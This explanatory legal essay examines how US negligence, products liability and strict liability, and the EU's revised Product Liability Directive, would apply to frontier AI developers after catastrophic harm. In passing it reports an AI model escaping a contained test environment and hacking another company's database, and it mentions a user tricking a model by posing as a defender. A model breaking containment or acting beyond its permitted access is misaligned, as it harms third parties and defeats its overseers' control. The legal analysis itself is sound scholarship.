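# Tort liability of frontier AI developers for catastrophic harm

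## What does tort law already demand of frontier AI developers?

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, usually for money. In the United States, judges have built most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. It applies to new technologies by default, so an injured person can sue before any legislature has passed a statute about the technology that caused the injury.

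Tort law already applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The most concerning harms are very large, such as an attack on a power grid, an engineered epidemic, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Legal scholars disagree about whether the prospect of paying damages can make developers careful about disasters on that scale. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and sometimes pay more than the victims lost. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case for the opposing view. He would keep liability for carelessness as the foundation and add safety regulation.

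Ramakrishnan states that the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

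Plaintiffs can usually establish that an AI developer owed them a duty of care. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they are customers. In their hypothetical example, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners can sue the company even though they never dealt with it. Ramakrishnan recounts a similar real incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

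Courts recognise a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer may have no negligence claim if a developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds them. This limit could matter a good deal in a catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack that stopped a country's payment systems for a week might ruin thousands of firms without damaging any property.

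The classic test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand put the answer as a comparison, now known as the Hand formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

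B < P × L

where P, strictly, is the amount of probability that the precaution would remove. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. The test removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, and 0.0005 × $10 billion is $5 million. It costs less than the harm it prevents on average, so a developer who skips it is negligent.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. In this example, the $2 million test is justified only if it lowers the probability of the $10 billion harm by at least 0.02 percentage points. A court would have difficulty telling a reduction of 0.02 points from one of 0.05. A carmaker's experts can draw on accident records for millions of cars, but no such record exists for AI-enabled epidemics. The available evidence consists of test results on what a model can do in a laboratory setting, and experts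 disagree about what those results imply. The next model may make both the results and the experts' views out of date.

In practice, juries seldom do this calculation. The standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, directs jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat breach of a safety statute as powerful and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give heavy weight to a failure to follow industry standards. A developer that skips a test its rivals all run would therefore struggle to defend itself, whatever the probability of harm. Industry practice is a less useful guide when every developer skips the test. A court can still find fault, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) when he held that tugboats were unseaworthy because they lacked radios, which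 few tugs then carried. But a plaintiff who argues that the whole industry is careless needs some other proof of what care requires, and will soon have to argue about probabilities again.

Causation is even harder to prove. The plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer tested too little, for example, the plaintiff must show that more testing would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil has argued that plaintiffs will often be unable to show this because AI models are opaque.

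Ramakrishnan replies that judges have faced this problem before and relaxed the rules to deal with it. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further. It said a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

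This reply works, but only for a plaintiff who knows which model did the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the victim of a cyberattack may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. Courts once let women injured by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because no one could tell which company had made a particular pill. That precedent fits AI models poorly because the pills were chemically the same, whereas models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them.

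A 2025 California statute bars defendants from escaping liability on the ground that the AI acted autonomously.

### When someone else commits the crime

Many of the AI disasters that people fear involve a criminal, such as a terrorist or a hacker, misusing a developer's model. In such cases, plaintiffs face the doctrine of proximate cause, which cuts off liability for consequences too remote from the defendant's conduct. An intervening crime used to cut off liability almost automatically. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. If so, a jury may decide whether the defendant took reasonable precautions against it.

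Frontier developers have themselves produced much of the evidence that misuse of their models is foreseeable, because they test for it and publish warnings about it. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that has published such a finding can hardly tell a jury that it had not considered biological misuse.

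Even when harm is foreseeable, judges can rule that the defendant had no duty to prevent it. Car dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, but courts do not make them check for a valid license. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over shootings for similar policy reasons. Others have allowed such suits, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide similarly over AI misuse.

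A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, raises these questions. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the family alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The complaint's central charge, quoted by ABC 17 News, is that ChatGPT's design created an "obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public." OpenAI responded publicly that the chatbot gave factual responses that anyone could have found online and did not encourage anything illegal, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*.

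OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By mid-October 2026, Chabba's widow had filed a response arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court had not yet ruled on the motion. Meanwhile, a survivor of the shooting had brought a separate federal suit, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

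The two sides are partly addressing different claims. OpenAI's point about knowledge is strong against the claim that it should have warned someone about this particular man, but weaker against the design claim, since a manufacturer can foresee a type of crime without foreseeing a particular one. The design claim's weakness is causation. If the gunman could have learned the busy hours from a search engine, or by standing outside the building, it is hard to say that a safer ChatGPT would have saved anyone. A plaintiff would have a much better case on causation if the attacker had used a model to design a pathogen, which few people could do alone.

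Plaintiffs have started to obtain evidence of what a developer could have seen in a user's conversations. Eight people died in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new suits over that attack. In December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

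Logs exist because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can run a copy. The developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model, and users can train its safeguards away. Some in the industry think that only the people who build specific applications should be liable for harm. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible but does not try to say how far liability for misuse should extend. The line is hard to draw because downstream modification covers very different cases. In his example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Blaming the developer seems wrong unless it had some reason to distrust the university. Blaming the developer seems much more reasonable if it publishes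 a model that can help make pathogens, with safeguards that a novice can remove in an afternoon.

Stolen weights are a clearer case, because courts are more willing to impose a duty on those who keep something very dangerous and fail to secure it against theft. The best precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax letters. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. A court that treated model weights similarly could hold a developer liable for poor security, even though others stole the weights and used them to cause harm.

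### Is a model a product?

Plaintiffs often add a second claim under products liability, the rules on harm caused by defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, which courts test for in two ways. They consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. This risk-benefit test is close to the Hand formula, even though lawyers call products liability strict.

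All of this applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether software is one. The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it, and it declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

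The ruling has limited weight because it is one trial court's decision at an early stage, and other courts have split over similar kinds of software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft app is a product, while a federal and a state trial court in California reached different answers about social media in 2023. No higher court will review *Garcia*, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that general-purpose law of this kind is ready to govern new technology and that courts can adapt it gradually, without new statutes. *Garcia* poses a difficulty for that view because courts adapt the law by deciding cases, and, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment.

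Even if every state called models products, Ramakrishnan shows that products liability would still not cover many cases, because it applies only to harm from a product that someone has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. There is no commercial distribution when an insider steals poorly guarded weights, or when a foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for testing. Nor is there any when a developer gives a trusted outside tester a copy of a model too dangerous to release, and a criminal on the tester's staff misuses it. The rules almost certainly don't cover a developer who publishes weights with no commercial motive either.

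The largest gap in product liability concerns models that a company uses only internally. Developers use their most capable models for their own research before releasing them, if they release them at all. A model that escapes during such work, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can injure people without ever having been on the market. Negligence presumptively covers all of these cases. For catastrophic risks in particular, then, winning on the "product" question would help plaintiffs less than the attention to it suggests.

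Courts could stretch the idea of distribution to cover models given away without commercial motive, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Products liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on such a model would be liable for the model's defects along with the developer. He also thinks the design test suits AI badly. A model's weights are found by automated trial and error during training rather than designed, so a jury that has to compare "alternative designs" may miss the better question of how much the developer tested the model before releasing it.

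### The European Union's new rules

American courts are still debating whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines "product" to include it. The directive's recitals name AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

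The most important changes concern proof. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then tells courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
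- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions are a real change for cases involving opaque models. Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt something like the malfunction rule within negligence law.

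Recoverable harm includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive also removes member states' old option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more, which could have limited compensation after a disaster. But it excludes property and data used for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim, so firms ruined by a week without payments could not recover their losses under it.

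A third party's crime protects a manufacturer less than it does in America. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. Manufacturers can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of poorly understood models will surely raise this defence, although member states may restrict it. Manufacturers also have a defence if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which should protect a developer whose unreleased weights are stolen. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

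The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though under the recitals a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, counts as a new release. Victims sue under national statutes, so if a country misses the deadline, they must wait for its legislation before they can use the new rules. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of an entirely new Product Liability Act in September 2025.

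The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the Product Liability Directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal covered fault-based claims, which each country's own law still governs. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved fault and met certain other conditions, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules, so the withdrawal mainly hurts claimants whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

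### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may also give American developers a defense. It protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but not Facebook.

The words "someone else" create a difficulty for AI developers, because the statute denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the developer's model composes the chatbot's answer. One can argue that the model only rearranges what others wrote, or that the user's prompt is the real source. This argument has some merit when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but very little when the model writes new computer code or a tailored plan. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil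 Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection, but the Court decided the case without resolving that question.

Appeals courts have also been narrowing Section 230 immunity in other ways. The Ninth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a website loses immunity for unlawful content it helps develop, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that the immunity does not bar a claim that an app's design is dangerous. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own speech. The court in *Garcia* did not address Section 230 because Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss on the First Amendment. Even a broad reading of Section 230 would do little for a developer whose weights were stolen or whose model escaped during testing, because those claims concern security and containment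 rather than publishing.

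## Should developers pay for catastrophic harm even when they were careful?

A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law, however many people its model injures. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil and others want it to cover frontier AI too, mainly for economic reasons.

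### Care and activity levels

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that people who endanger others make two choices. A driver, for example, decides how carefully to drive and how many miles to drive (the activity level). A negligence rule can lead drivers to take the right level of care, because those who take due care never have to pay damages, and due care costs them less than the damages they would otherwise owe. But careful drivers still have some accidents. Because they don't pay for those, they have no reason to count them when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they take the same care and also skip trips that are worth less to them than the harm they can expect to cause.

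Businesses respond to liability through prices. If a taxi company has to pay for every pedestrian its drivers hit, it raises its fares and people take fewer rides. A strictly liable AI developer would charge more for a dangerous model, or not release it.

Suppose a developer has taken every precaution worth taking, but releasing its model would still cause $30 million of expected harm and earn the developer $20 million. Under negligence, the developer can release the model and keep the $20 million, while the victims bear the harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $10 million, so it cancels the release. Strict liability gives the better result here because the release would have done more harm than good.

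Now suppose the release also brings $15 million of external benefits, which go to other people and earn the developer nothing. For example, volunteers might use the model to repair widely used free software. Total benefits are now $35 million against $30 million of harm, so the release is worthwhile. But the developer still earns only $20 million and would have to pay for the $30 million of harm under strict liability, so it would not release the model.

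In general, let b be what the developer earns, e the external benefit, and h the expected harm that remains after due care. The release is worthwhile if

b + e > h

Under negligence, a careful developer releases a model whenever its own expected benefit, b, is positive, but under strict liability it does so only when b is greater than the expected harm to others, h. Negligence therefore allows some releases that do more harm than good, while strict liability prevents some that are worthwhile only because of e, the benefit to others that the developer doesn't capture. The choice between the rules depends heavily on how large e and h are for frontier AI, and there are no good estimates of either.

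Shavell's argument works best when the victims are strangers who can do little to protect themselves. Customers who understand a risk already consider it when they buy. Shavell also proved that when the risk depends partly on how much victims engage in an activity, no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives. His argument applies well to an engineered epidemic, because most victims would have no dealings with the developer and few ways to avoid infection. It applies less well to a cyberattack, because companies can patch their software and choose what to connect to the internet.

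Shavell (2018) also argues, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, that courts can enforce only the precautions they can evaluate. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because it knows nobody could easily prove in court that it needed a new one. If the firm had to pay for any crane accident, it would decide whether to replace the crane by comparing the price of a new one with the risk.

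Strict liability gives developers a reason to take care in ways courts can't observe, which may matter more for AI than its effect on activity levels. Outsiders can check whether a developer ran a standard test, but they can't easily check how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave or how closely they read the results. A strictly liable developer has reason to do both well even if no court could tell whether it had.

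### What counts as abnormally dangerous

Courts reserve this kind of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. To identify them, they often look to the Restatements, influential summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
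- whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- how inappropriate the activity is to its location;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

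Training a frontier model arguably meets these tests. Only a handful of companies do it, and even a careful developer cannot be sure how a new model will behave. It is harder to show that the risk is high enough. The OpenAI model that escaped in July 2026 hacked a database, which shows that containment can fail but is little evidence of a risk of physical harm. Under the Second Restatement, a court can give separate weight to how bad the harm would be, which helps plaintiffs, but it must also consider the activity's value, which helps defendants. The activity's location, which matters a great deal for dynamite, hardly matters for software that can spread anywhere.

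Releasing a model fits the doctrine less well. If a terrorist misuses the model, not everyone involved has taken reasonable care, so the Third Restatement's wording seems to exclude that risk. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns, holding that the danger lies in improper use and not in the sale. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. The doctrine would more easily cover a released model that does something dangerous on its own.

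Common usage is another obstacle to strict liability. Shavell says an activity can count as common even if only one company does it, provided it is pervasive in the community. A gas company's pipelines are an example, and a court might say the same of a chatbot that much of the public uses. Courts have even treated operating a dam or transporting hazardous substances as common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread to many more developers soon, which would make them harder to call uncommon and so protect developers from strict liability as the danger spread.

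Shavell thinks the common-usage requirement is a mistake because society has more to gain from strict liability when an activity is common. If strict liability would make one blasting firm safer, it would make each of a hundred blasting firms safer. He found no other country that has the requirement, and he says the advisers on the first Restatement devised it themselves in 1938. These are good reasons for a legislature to drop the requirement, but a trial judge has less freedom to ignore it.

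### The case for strict liability

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a pet tiger, where people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He complains that courts ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to ask likewise whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all.

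Weil does not think following best practice is enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Sometimes the responsible choice is to wait until the science improves. Developers understand their own models better than any regulator, so he would make them pay for the harm they cause and let them decide when a model is ready. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behavior researchers cannot yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Renee Henson also defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI in a 2024 *Temple Law Review* article that treats AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

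Weil argues that AI developers differ from gun makers because they can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for some misuse, but it supports negligence as much as strict liability, because a developer that leaves out a good, available safeguard is careless.

He also doubts that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. He argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to bear the cost of liability through higher prices. That is true in the first version of the example above but not in the second, because customers do not pay for external benefits.

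### External benefits and the subsidy reply

Ramakrishnan's first objection to a general rule of strict liability concerns external benefits, which are benefits that a technology's makers cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches a novice to code so well that the novice hacks into a crypto wallet and steals the funds. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which seems absurd. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as computers and the internet, are especially likely to produce such benefits.

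He also worries that developers would make their models less useful to avoid liability. Suppose a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's advice on medicine doses to harm themselves. It might train the model to say very little about doses, even though most people who ask have good reasons. A developer liable for every wrong diagnosis, however reasonable, might not let its model offer diagnoses at all.

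Shavell and Weil both reply that the government should subsidize external benefits. In the example, a $15 million subsidy would bring the strictly liable developer's total gain to $35 million, which exceeds the $30 million of harm, so the developer would go ahead. In the version with no external benefits, the developer would get no subsidy and would cancel. In theory, then, strict liability with a subsidy leads to the right decision in both cases.

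Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses. He argues more convincingly that a subsidy for a developer's work in general does not affect its decisions about particular requests. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could be misused by a criminal. If the developer gets the same subsidy either way, and faces liability only if the model writes the code, it will want the model to refuse. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances. No legislature is likely to enact such a subsidy soon, so he thinks courts should not impose strict liability in the meantime.

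This is a convincing argument against strict liability for every harm that AI causes. It is weaker against a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, because that rule would not cover the coding tutor or the medical chatbot. Ramakrishnan replies that the line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would count. He thinks courts could draw the line only by weighing risks and justifications, as they already do in negligence cases.

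He adds that even very dangerous capabilities can have large external benefits. A model that helps criminals attack computer systems may help defenders even more. This is more plausible for hacking than for biology, because defenders can often patch software quickly, while vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for models that help people make pathogens than for models that help them hack.

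### Can a release itself be negligent?

Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law ignores the decision to release a model. In his view, a dangerous release can be described as either too much activity or too little care, and courts can find both negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

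Ramakrishnan accepts that courts ignore some choices about activity, such as a driver taking a longer, prettier route, but he thinks they do so because social norms permit those risks. Social norms do not permit a company to release a model that might do something terrible, even if that behavior is hard to predict. He found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

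If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence could give the right result in both versions of the example without a subsidy. A jury would find the release negligent if it brought $20 million of benefits and $30 million of harm, but not if the benefits were $35 million. But the jury would need to know these figures, which are at least as hard to estimate for a whole release as for a single safety test. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish what harm the model caused, and the developer makes the estimates.

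Ramakrishnan's precedents are also easier cases. A drug that nobody should take has no benefits to weigh against its risks, and the cricket club in *Bolton* won. Juries would find it much harder to decide that a developer was negligent to release a model that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster. Under the Third Restatement, a judge may rule out a claim that merely making a product was negligent. So courts can hold a developer liable for deciding to release a model, but developers may not expect them to do it often.

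### A model bill for state legislatures

Legislatures can avoid the doctrinal problems by simply declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the nonprofit published in July 2026 for states to adopt, would do this for developing, training and releasing frontier models. Developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm," which means any of the following:

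- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The bill covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of computing. That number is in brackets in the text, so each state could choose its own. The model must also be able to perform tasks in at least two cognitive domains, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on this scale.

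If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly liable. A victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then recover money from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years, including one caused by a modified version. Independent firms that deploy, resell or build on a model would be exempt, as would cloud providers, universities and users, but all of them could still be liable under other laws, such as negligence. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to these firms.

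The thresholds only partly keep ordinary accidents out, as they are meant to, because the 100 deaths can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Suppose tens of millions of people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and 100 of them die in a year because of reasonable but mistaken answers. The developer could be strictly liable even if the chatbot saved thousands of other lives. Ramakrishnan's objection about external benefits then applies again, and the bill provides no subsidy to answer it. Counting only deaths from a single event, or from closely connected events, would fit the bill's purpose better.

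The AI liability bills that Ramakrishnan lists take other approaches. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under principles drawn from products liability. A California statute lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

### Vicarious liability for AI agents

Some scholars propose a form of strict liability that treats AI agents like employees. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as buying goods or writing software. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A developer or user could similarly have to pay for an agent's wrongs.

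Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be held liable. A court would have to ask whether the agent's actions would have been wrongful if a human had taken them. Ramakrishnan thinks this test works well enough for deliberate wrongs. If an agent hires a hitman to achieve some goal, a court can treat that as an intentional act without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

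Comparison is a poor way to judge carelessness. A court would learn nothing from comparing a medical model's error rate with that of human doctors if most doctors had come to rely on the same model. For many other tasks, there is no obvious group of humans or other AI agents to compare with.

Vicarious liability also misses some of the most dangerous cases. An employer is liable only for people who work on its behalf, and a model that a criminal has downloaded does not work for its developer. Even when a developer still controls the model, the test wrongly focuses on the model's conduct instead of the developer's. Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by pretending to work on defenses against it. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, but the developer may have failed to install a monitoring system that would have spotted the user's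 real purpose. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer was careful, not whether the model was.

Vicarious liability does have one advantage, since it could cover fraud and other wrongs that cause only financial loss. Ramakrishnan would cover these wrongs by expanding negligence, so that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who defrauded outsiders. But the bank had reason to suspect that employee, so the case gives less support for a duty covering agents that have shown no sign of dishonesty.

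### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make carelessness easier to prove. If a model plainly malfunctioned, that alone would let a jury find the developer negligent. The plaintiff would not need expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because many of the best-qualified people have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behavior that violates clear expectations of safety.

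The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets juries infer negligence when an accident is of a kind that usually results from negligence. The proposal would help most when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a company's computers. It would help less with misuse, because a model that obeys a criminal's innocent-looking request has not clearly malfunctioned.

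The inference from malfunction to carelessness is also weaker for frontier models than for ordinary products. Ramakrishnan reasons that a developer whose model malfunctions badly either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Weil worries about a third possibility, that the developer tested thoroughly and the tests did not reveal the problem. If that happens often, a malfunction is weak evidence of carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a developer that persuades the jury it tested thoroughly pays nothing and the victims bear the loss, while under Weil's rule the developer pays.

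## Can liability deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for?

A company can lose only what it has. If a model causes $200 billion of harm and its developer has $5 billion, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims never receive the other $195 billion. For the developer, the disaster is no worse financially than a $5 billion accident. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that strict liability gives such companies too little reason to take care, and that a negligence rule does somewhat better.

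### How bankruptcy weakens liability

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets and a model that has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows each regime's cost to the developer under strict liability and its cost to society, counting the full $200 billion of harm.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss of assets | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
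|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one. Moving up to the advanced regime would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected losses.

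Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it does what the court requires. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer complies, because the $50 million cost is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose by buying the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to buy the basic regime and take that risk. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his numbers a company that cared only about money would not do so. The court would therefore get a safer result by requiring the advanced regime than by requiring the comprehensive one.

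Because richer developers have more to lose, strict liability with these numbers leads a developer to choose the comprehensive regime once it has more than $37.5 billion. Under negligence, the threshold is $30 billion, provided courts require the comprehensive regime. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not eliminate it.

The largest developers are worth much more than that, but the worst disasters would also cost much more than $200 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Ramakrishnan gives a second example, in which a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the less dangerous release, since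 either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing that release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its executives that good testing offers some protection against ruin.

Negligence has this advantage only for precautions that courts can identify and observe.

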